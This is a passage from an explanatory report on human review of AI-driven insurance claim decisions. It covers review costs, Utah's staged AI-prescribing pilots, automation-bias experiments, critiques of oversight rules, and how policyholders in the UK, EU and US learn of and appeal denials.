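Reviewing all 10,800 denials for 15 minutes each takes 2,700 hours. If a handler can spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews, the insurer needs the equivalent of 1.8 full-time handlers. At $50 an hour, the reviews cost $135,000, or $1.35 for each of the 100,000 claims received. This seems affordable for an insurer of that size. If the model also makes 6,000 partial payments, reviewing them adds 1,500 hours and $75,000.

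Suppose the insurer employs only one handler. Reviewing all 10,800 denials would leave just over eight minutes for each. At 15 minutes each, the handler could review only 6,000. If the other 4,800 fell below the $187.50 break-even point, reviewing only the denials above it would exactly fill the handler's hours. Skipping the 4,800 small denials would save the insurer 1,200 hours, or $60,000, but if one in six of them was also wrong, 800 people would lose money without a review.

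Claims also arrive unevenly. A storm that produced 2,000 possible denials in one week would require 500 hours of review, or more than 12 people working 40 hours each. A manager with two handlers would be tempted to shorten the reviews or temporarily raise the confidence threshold. The routing rule should specify beforehand what will happen in such a week. For example, the insurer could pay small disputed claims, bring in trained staff from other departments, and tell the remaining customers how long they will wait.

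### Utah's staged review of AI prescribing

Routing rules can also change as evidence about a system accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. The pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
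|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About 500 more | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

In a Utah pilot that lets AI prescribe acne treatments, patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't get the results they want go to a clinician. The details come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

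According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, systems in the state's clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before review becomes lighter. The state has to approve that target, whereas insurers usually choose their own. The system must also pass a case to a person if it detects a safety concern or a mismatch in the patient's records, and patients can ask for a human at any time without giving a reason.

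Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but agreement is an imperfect test because a physician who sees the recommendation first may agree too readily. A hundred patients is also a small sample. If physicians agreed with 96 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. For an insurer with 100,000 claims, that range means roughly 2,000 to 10,000 disagreements.

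Utah has tightened the test for moving to lighter review in another pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic at first had to complete 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines, because success with one group is weak evidence about another. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a practitioner still had to authorise every request. An insurer could likewise require separate evidence for each type of claim, since 250 correct decisions about cracked windscreens would be weak evidence that a system can handle claims for burned kitchens.

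Insurers could copy the later stages more safely for payments than for denials. A wrong payment found in a weekly sample has lost the insurer some money, but by the time a sample turns up a wrong denial, the customer may already have borrowed money for the repair or gone without treatment. Insurers also save $12.50 each time they skip a review, whereas Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by passing fewer cases to people. An insurer that relaxes its reviews should decide in advance when to restore them, for example after a vendor updates the model or when a sample shows more errors than the agreed limit.

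## How a reviewer examines a case and why errors are missed

Once a routing rule sends a possible denial to a handler, the outcome for the customer depends on how the handler reviews the file. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers catch 40% of wrong denials. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists who were given bad advice they thought came from a machine caught the error only 20% of the time.

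### Seven steps on one claim

In the earlier example, a driver scraped her car along a concrete pillar. The system recommends paying her £210 instead of £390 because it classes the £180 scratch on the rear door as older damage. A sound review of that recommendation has seven steps.

| Step | What the handler does on this claim |
|---|---|
| Open the whole file | Looks at the claim form, the repairer's estimate and every photograph, not just the one attached to the recommendation |
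| Read the policy term | Finds that the policy covers accidental damage during the period of insurance, so what matters is when the scratch happened |
| Form a provisional view | Notes, before seeing the recommendation, that the marks on the bumper and door are at the same height and probably come from one scrape |
| Compare | Reads "door damage older" and looks for anything that might support it, such as rust or dirt in the scratch |
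| Seek missing facts | Calls the repairer, who finds concrete dust in the scratch and no rust |
| Decide | Approves the full £390 |
| Write reasons | Records the matching heights, the dust and the repairer's name |

Reading the policy term keeps the reviewer from just repeating the system's check. A reviewer at UMR who had checked emergency claims against the company's list of diagnosis codes, without reading the plan, would have confirmed every wrong denial.

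The handler can form a provisional view only if the software lets them open the file without seeing the recommendation. A short note of that view, such as "one scrape, pay in full", is enough for the handler and others to see any later change of mind.

The phone call is probably the most valuable step here, because the handler may not be able to decide from the photographs alone. A pale line on dark paint could be an old scratch or a reflection, and looking at it for another ten minutes may not show which.

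Reasons should be specific enough that they would be false of most other claims. A handler could write "The damage is not consistent with the reported incident" about thousands of claims without reading the files. If the handler had agreed with the system, a useful reason would have been that a photograph from January already showed the mark. The driver could then check the photograph and reply. Having to write a specific reason may also help a handler notice that they have no evidence for it.

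A medical review follows the same steps but uses the plan's definition of medical necessity, the patient's records and a call to the treating doctor. A reviewer could not do any of this in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on a claim. But reviewers with plenty of time also miss errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can make people overlook problems a system failed to flag, or act on its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both mistakes in aviation and monitoring work, and finds evidence that the bias persists with newer AI tools. Most of the experiments below tested doctors, recruiters, bankers or members of the public, so they are indirect evidence about claims handlers.

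*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
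|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice and has no baseline without advice, so part of each gap exists because good suggestions helped. The 30% rate of bad advice was also high. Even so, these specialists were doing a version of their own job, and the most experienced of them got more than half of the badly advised cases wrong.

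Pathologists who gave their own answer first seem to have done much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI estimate and then gave a final answer. Across 560 assessments, they crossed a 25% threshold to follow the AI only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The share of wrong advice that they accepted must be higher than 7%, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. The two medical experiments also used different tasks, so the order of information can't explain all of the difference between their results.

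Some of the research may exaggerate the problem by testing people who have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The radiologists are an exception to this pattern. An insurance handler may fall in between, because they know the work but have a long queue and no personal stake in the driver's £180.

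### Professionals who oversaw a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had added well or repaid generously.

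The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three conditions. In the first, 460 people decided alone. In the second, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. In the third, 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

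The reviewers rejected much of the AI's good advice but still absorbed some of its bias. People who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also moved choices against Italian applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can therefore be sceptical of a system and still be influenced by its bad advice.

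In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar influence in a test with 528 people and simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of certain races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants saw five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and chose three to interview. They chose first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices tended to mirror the bias.

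So if an insurer's testers miss a difference between groups, such as the example model's higher rate of wrong denials for customers over 75, the insurer should not expect handlers to remove it.

### People with AI, compared with each alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. Results varied a great deal, but on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

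Most of those experiments predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analyzed 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for, read and code the studies. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average assisted person would score higher than about 70% of unassisted people if scores follow a bell curve. But on the 171 effects for which researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

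Both results can be true of the same claims department. An insurer that compares its handlers' work before and after they receive an AI tool may see a clear improvement and never notice that the tool would have done better alone. The averages mix very different tasks, including writing and other creative work, and an insurer can't use them to predict what will happen in any one office.

Insurance research has mostly addressed the question indirectly. *Decision-Aware Predictive Model Selection for Workforce Allocation* (2024) used records from a car insurer to predict whether each of 53 underwriters would accept or reject a given request. It modelled each underwriter separately to capture individual habits, which suggests that a decision may depend partly on which underwriter handles the request. It did not test how underwriters respond to advice. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting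 with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), which tested an AI system on 500 prepared cases, lists over-reliance by underwriters as a risk and recommends comparing how often underwriters accept the system's recommendations with how often those recommendations are correct.

Mello and colleagues report that health insurance claims staff often lack clinical expertise, are under extreme time pressure and may struggle to detect errors in AI output. They add that some tools learn from which outputs users accept. If a reviewer accepts an incorrect output, such a tool may become more likely to repeat the error.

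### What a 40% catch rate leaves behind

In the running example, a model denies 10,800 of 100,000 claims, and 1,800 of the denials are wrong. Suppose handlers review every denial, catch 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones. Both percentages are assumptions, and an insurer would have to measure its own.

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,800 | 9,000 | 10,800 |
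| Reversed by handlers | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Still denied | 1,080 | 8,820 | 9,900 |

The review is worth having. It corrects 720 errors and introduces 180, so four out of five reversals are right. But 1,080 people with valid claims are still denied. They make up about one in nine of all people denied, down from one in six before the review.

Those 1,080 may even be worse off in one respect. If they read in the letter that a trained person has examined their claim, some will see no point in complaining.

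### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks this kind of false reassurance is a reason to stop relying on human oversight rules. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that a person keep the discretion to disagree, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". (Green uses "human oversight" for a person's judgment on a single decision, which is closer to what human review means here.)

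Green first objects that most people can't do what these rules require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Organisations also usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the original prediction.

The second objection is that the rules make bad systems seem acceptable. If everyone believes that a person will catch the errors, nobody insists on fixing or abandoning the algorithm. Green argues that an algorithm needing many overrides should be improved or withdrawn. The person at the end of the process is also easy to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative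 work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

An organisation can also promote its algorithm's accuracy and then point to human review when the algorithm is criticised. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. An insurer could similarly tell investors that its model outperforms its handlers while telling customers that its handlers make the decisions.

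One reply is that even poor review can do some good. Green's evidence often concerns people who could change a decision in either direction. American judges, for example, frequently overrode advice to release defendants and detained them. Handlers who see only possible denials and can only pay more can't make a decision worse for the claimant. The worst they can do is pay claims that the policy doesn't cover, which in the example happens once for every four wrong denials they correct.

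Green also concedes that better designs may help, and cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. More recently, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helps people decide better, but that adding a person to a strong AI often makes decisions less accurate than the AI's alone.

Another reply is that Green's hardest cases don't apply to insurance claims. He argues that even perfect review could not justify some tools, such as police facial recognition, because any use of them is unjust. A claims model that paid exactly what each policy covers would not be unjust in this way.

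Green's objection to false reassurance still holds despite these replies, and it is strongest where an insurer offers review instead of testing. EIOPA and the IAIS allow insurers to use human oversight to make up for a model that is hard to explain. On Green's argument, an insurer should be able to do this only if it has evidence that its reviewers catch that model's errors.

Green makes a similar proposal for governments. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, show that any human oversight works, and get the public's approval before using the algorithm. A public vote on each insurer's claims model seems impractical, but an insurance supervisor could ask for the same written evidence.

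### Which design choices have evidence behind them

Some of the best-supported findings concern the order in which reviewers see information. Green, though generally pessimistic, cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary decision. The pathology results fit this. An insurer can apply it cheaply by hiding the recommendation until the handler has recorded a view. Timing may matter in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions delivered while doctors were still questioning a patient, and concluded that the value of such tools may depend on how they fit into a doctor's reasoning.

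Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a model often did no better than on their first attempt, or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

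These findings may be compatible. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept advice, it will help on average whenever the advice is usually right, but it will hurt in the cases where the advice is wrong, which are the ones a reviewer of denials is there to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. The most useful explanation is therefore likely to be one the handler can check, such as "the mark appears in a photograph dated 12 January", rather than one that gives the handler nothing to look up, such as "the door contributed 70% to the score".

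Giving reviewers more time does not guarantee fewer mistakes. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. An insurer should still allow enough time to read the file, because every later step of the review depends on reading it.

Workload matters partly because disagreeing is often more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If a handler can confirm a denial with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reverse it, some wrong denials will stand because reversing them takes more work. Requiring similar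 written reasons for both outcomes reduces the difference in effort.

Several studies suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after the researchers allowed for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of more advanced training, but it included only 20 trainee radiologists. Experience did not fully protect the mammogram readers.

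Reviewers need the authority to reverse a decision so that they can correct the errors they find, but even those with full formal authority may defer to what the company wants. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

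The evidence on pay is weaker and somewhat puzzling. The survey of explainable AI studies suggests that people check more carefully when they have something to gain, yet the recruiters and bankers, who earned more for good choices, still ignored advice that would have made them money. Perhaps they didn't know how good the advice was. The insurance evidence on targets consists largely of allegations that companies pressed reviewers to keep to an algorithm's predictions. Paying handlers per completed file rewards them for agreeing with the model, even if the insurer never mentions it, because confirming a decision takes less time than phoning a repairer.

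Simple arithmetic gives an upper estimate of the benefit of a second reader. If an equally good handler reviewed the 9,900 denials that the first left standing, they would correct another 432 and mistakenly reverse about 176, leaving 648 wrong denials instead of 1,080. At 15 minutes per case and $50 an hour, this would cost about $124,000, or $286 for each extra correction, compared with $187.50 per correction for the first review. The second reader would probably do worse than this in practice, because the easy errors are already gone and two people who trained together tend to miss the same things. Hiding the first handler's decision as well as the model's would help. Most insurers could reasonably reserve second readings for costly or irreversible denials.

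### When the model is better than the reviewer

A reviewer can do more harm than good if the model is accurate enough. Using the symbols from the earlier formula, q is the share of denials that are wrong and d is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one. If f is the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct one, review reduces the number of errors only when:

q × d > (1 − q) × f

If reviewers correct 40% of wrong denials (d) and overturn 2% of correct ones (f), they fix as many errors as they introduce when the share of denials that are wrong (q) is about 4.8%, or one in 21. The example model's share is far higher, at one in six. But if a new version made only 180 wrong denials along with its 9,000 correct ones, the same reviewers would correct 72 errors and introduce 180.

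This comparison gives both kinds of error equal weight. If a wrong denial is five times as harmful as a wrong payment, the break-even point falls to about 1%, and reviewing the new version's denials is still worthwhile. These figures also depend on reviewers staying as good as they were. They may get worse, because the model's remaining errors are likely to be subtle, and a handler who has seen 50 correct denials in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

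Results from medicine suggest how far a model can outperform human experts. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented results from MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Individual physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

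The comparison did not include teams of specialists, and the simulation did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston. Still, it would be hard to argue from these scores that a general physician should routinely correct the system's diagnoses. An earlier trial suggests that doctors given a strong model don't automatically perform as well as the model does. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted group.

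Coverage decisions leave more for a person to do than diagnoses do. A published diagnostic case has an answer that doctors have already worked out, but whether a plan covers an operation depends on the contract as well as the illness, and reasonable people can disagree about terms such as "medically necessary". MAI-DxO could also request any test and get a result, whereas a coverage model may have only the pages that a clinic uploaded. An insurer can also save money when a claim is wrongly denied, while nobody running the diagnostic test saved money from a wrong answer.

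Green suggests deciding between people and algorithms by asking how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy model could mostly handle decisions that follow fixed rules, such as whether an invoice exceeds the policy limit. People would still handle most decisions that depend on a vague term or a claimant's unusual circumstances, even if the model were very accurate on average. Schwarcz would add that claimants have an interest in being heard whether or not it changes the result, and this interest doesn't weaken as models improve.

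If a model judges photographs better than any handler, asking a handler to judge them again is probably a poor use of the handler's time. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though their analysis can't prove that dividing the work was the cause. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment also thought they were best at considering a candidate's particular situation. In the driver's claim, the model could assess the scratch while the handler read the policy term, spoke to her and called the repairer. The handler would then have grounds to overrule even an excellent model, because the photographs didn't show the concrete dust.

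## How a policyholder learns of a decision and challenges it

In the example of 100,000 motor claims, 1,080 people with valid claims are still denied after handlers have reviewed every one. They can get their money only by challenging the decision. For a challenge to work, a customer has to learn that an automated system took part in the decision, get the reasons and see the file. She also needs to be able to add facts, have a different person review the claim afresh, and go to an outside body if she still disagrees.

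### Two letters about the same scratch

Suppose the driver's insurer let its system take £180 off her claim without involving a handler. It could send her either of these letters.

| | Useless letter | Useful letter |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | "We have settled your claim for £210." | "Your repairer estimated £640. We accept £460 for the bumper but not £180 for the rear door. After your £250 excess, we will pay £210." |
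| Who decided | Nothing | "Our software assessed your photographs. No employee has looked at your claim." |
| The reason | "Some damage was unrelated to the incident." | "The software classed the door scratch as older than your accident on 3 March, because of the pale line in your fourth photograph." |
| What could change it | Nothing | "A photograph of the door from shortly before 3 March, or a note from your repairer about rust or dirt in the scratch." |
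| How to challenge it | "For queries, see our website." | "Reply to this message. A claims handler will look at everything again and answer by 14 April. If you still disagree, you can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge." |

A driver who receives the first letter may not realise that the door is the problem. If she receives the second, she knows to call the repairer, who can tell her about the concrete dust.

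Insurers' one fair objection to giving specific reasons is that dishonest customers learn from them what to hide. But an insurer could keep its fraud checks secret and still tell a customer which part of her claim it refused and on what evidence.

American health insurers often give vague reasons for denials, even when they report to the government. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. The most common reason those insurers gave for denying claims from in-network providers was "other", at 36%. Administrative reasons made up 25% and medical necessity 5%. The denial letters sent to patients may be more specific.

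### Britain's four safeguards

When a UK insurer makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C gives the customer four safeguards. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains each one.

| Safeguard | What the draft expects |
|---|---|
| Information about the decision | The factors behind this particular result, whether the company used profiling or another company's data, and how to challenge the outcome |
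| A chance to make representations | An easy way for the customer to give her view and supply facts the company missed |
| Human intervention | A review by a trained person who can change the result, has all the original data and considers any new evidence |
| A way to contest the decision | A clear process for challenging it |

A general privacy notice doesn't satisfy the first safeguard, because the customer needs to know what happened in her own case. She doesn't have to invoke the other three separately. If the driver replies, "Please look again, the pillar caused both marks," she is probably using all three at once. The insurer must act within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

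Checking a sample of claims does not count as human intervention, because the customer has to be able to ask for intervention. The ICO also wants companies to keep a record of each review and to investigate the system if reviewers regularly change its decisions.

The safeguards don't clearly entitle the driver to a second reviewer if the first agrees with the system. They also don't apply if a handler took a meaningful part in the original decision. In either case she would have to use the insurer's ordinary complaints procedure.

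She can separately ask for the personal information that the insurer holds about her. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) suggests giving people secure online access to it, which would let the driver check that the system had used the right photographs. It also warns against technical explanations of algorithms or code. (The ICO's functions passed to a new body, the Information Commission, on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

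### Explanations in the European Union

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case (C-203/22) in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

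Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An insurer therefore can't refuse a request for information simply by saying that its vendor won't reveal the model.

An explanation of what would have changed the result suits the driver's claim well. EIOPA accepts that insurers can't always fully explain the output of systems that process images. But her insurer could run the photograph through the system again with the reflection edited out. If the system then approved payment for the door, she would have a short, usable explanation, and the insurer would have found a fault in its model.

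The ruling interprets a right that applies to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person made the final choice. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. An applicant for life insurance could use it after an underwriter had approved the system's refusal. But it applies only to the Act's listed high-risk uses, so it generally won't help someone whose claim an insurer has denied. Article 86 may also have little effect before the main rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

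For most claims, EU customers rely on EIOPA's Opinion, which they can't enforce themselves. Under the Opinion, insurers should explain in simple language how AI influenced a decision that materially affects a customer, if the customer asks. But a customer who doesn't suspect that AI was involved has no reason to ask.

EIOPA also thinks that insurers' existing complaints procedures "would normally suffice" for people harmed by AI. This is sensible up to a point, because a separate procedure for AI would be hard to use for someone who didn't know whether a person or a model had refused her claim. But an ordinary complaints handler may see only the final letter and the claim form. To correct the driver's claim, the handler needs the photographs, the system's output, and permission to disagree with that output. BETTER FINANCE, which represents policyholders, had asked for redress to be "effective",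 which having a complaints department does not guarantee.

### American appeals and external review

Americans with private health insurance can first appeal to the insurer. According to KFF, the federal rules for employers' plans became the basis for the rules on all private health cover. Under the employer-plan rules, the person deciding the appeal can't be the one who made the original decision, or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. The patient can get free copies of the documents relevant to the claim.

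These rules are written as if a person made the first decision. If software made it, almost any employee would count as a different person, including one who had spent all year approving the software's recommendations. A patient would do better with a reviewer who hadn't seen the software's recommendation.

If the insurer upholds a denial, the patient may be able to appeal to an external reviewer independent of the plan. External review is available only for certain types of claim, and few people use it. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. HealthCare.gov customers took at least 5,881 claims to external review in 2024, about 4% of the denials insurers had upheld.

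Medicare Advantage plans must automatically send any denial they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer. This helps patients who would have given up after losing the first appeal, but they still have to make that appeal themselves.

American drivers and homeowners generally have no equivalent of external medical review. They can complain to their state's insurance department or sue, but both are slow ways to recover a small sum such as $180.

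### What an ombudsman does with a model's decision

In the UK, a customer can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, usually after giving the insurer eight weeks to respond. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances of the case, whether a person or a computer made the insurer's decision. The insurer has to accept the result if the customer does.

The main question for the driver would be whether the evidence supports the £180 deduction. If the insurer could offer only the model's classification, the repairer's account of fresh damage and concrete dust should carry more weight. The insurer might reply that its model classifies 98% of scratches correctly, but that is only a reason to expect that it was right about hers, and the repairer's account is evidence that it was wrong.

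An ombudsman can get the driver her money without finding out what is wrong with the model. If the same fault has affected 1,000 other drivers, someone has to notice the pattern and make the insurer look for those drivers.

The process is also slow for a small sum. From April to June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation. With the insurer's eight weeks added, the driver could easily wait five months. The service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* says the service is exploring AI tools for its own work. If it used them to summarise evidence, its staff, like claims handlers, could miss whatever the summary left out.

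### How many people appeal, and how many win

The American figures below come from KFF. The Marketplace report and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) contain the 2024 figures, and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) contains those for 2025.

| Type of decision | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
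|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% |

(The last row has a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of denials on appeal, while the counts it gives work out at 63%.)

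The apparent fall in the share of appealed denials that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned, from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, probably doesn't mean that appeals became much harder to win. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and counts partial successes. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by the number of customers instead of the number of appeals. This gives insurers with few appeals, such as Kaiser Permanente, much more influence on the average than weighting by appeals would. Kaiser's patients appealed just 1.6% of its denials in 2024, and it overturned only 40% of appealed denials in 2025.

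British figures cover more types of insurance. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported these for January to March 2026:

| Type of cover | New complaints | Complaints upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Car or motorcycle | 3,968 | 34% |
| Buildings | 1,726 | 38% |
| Travel | 1,239 | 34% |
| Pet | 587 | 38% |
| Private medical or dental | 523 | 20% |
| Contents | 454 | 30% |
| Income protection | 294 | 20% |
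| Term life | 211 | 16% |
| Critical illness | 201 | 14% |

These complaints include delays and poor service as well as denials. The percentages refer to cases the ombudsman resolved in the quarter, many of which people had brought earlier. In the following quarter, complaints about health and protection insurance rose and uphold rates generally fell, according to Health and Protection's *Protection and health insurance complaints continue rising*.

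Most people who complain to their insurer do not go on to the ombudsman. The two half-year figures in Insurance Business' *Insurance complaints fall* add up to 61,012 complaints to insurers about travel insurance in 2025. Insurance Times reports that 4,553 reached the ombudsman that year, or about one for every 13 made to insurers. Some of the other customers will have got what they wanted from the insurer, and some will have given up.

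### Why reversal rates mislead

An insurer can have a 71% success rate on appeal even when most of its denials are correct. In the running example, 9,900 denials remain after review, of which 1,080 (11%) are wrong. Suppose 10% of the people wrongly denied appeal, 0.5% of the others do, and the insurer decides every appeal correctly. Then about 152 people appeal, and 108 of them (71%) succeed.

| | Denials | Appeals | Successful appeals |
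|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,080 | 108 | 108 |
| Correct | 8,820 | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 9,900 | 152 | 108 (71%) |

The success rate is 71% because people with good cases are much more likely to appeal. The other 972 people with valid claims never challenge the decision, so the appeal figures don't include them.

If 5% of the people with correct denials now appeal, they make 441 appeals, and the success rate drops to 20% even though the insurer has made the same mistakes. This may partly explain the British figures. A critical illness policy can pay a very large sum, so a customer might complain even with a weak case. Few people would spend months arguing over a small sum unless they were fairly sure of winning.

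A low success rate can also mean that the insurer reviews appeals poorly. If the insurer wrongly rejected half of the 108 valid appeals, the success rate would fall from 71% to 36%, and an outsider might think its decisions were more accurate. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may examine appeals more closely because an independent reviewer will see any denial they uphold. Their high reversal rates could then partly reflect more careful review of appeals.

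KFF notes that some appeals may also succeed because the original request lacked a document the insurer needed, which is one reason to be cautious about the 90% figure cited for nH Predict.

### Appeals that AI writes

Patients and doctors can now use AI tools to turn medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines into an appeal letter. KFF reports that some of these tools charge a fee and others are free. The tools should help people who have a good case but find the paperwork too daunting.

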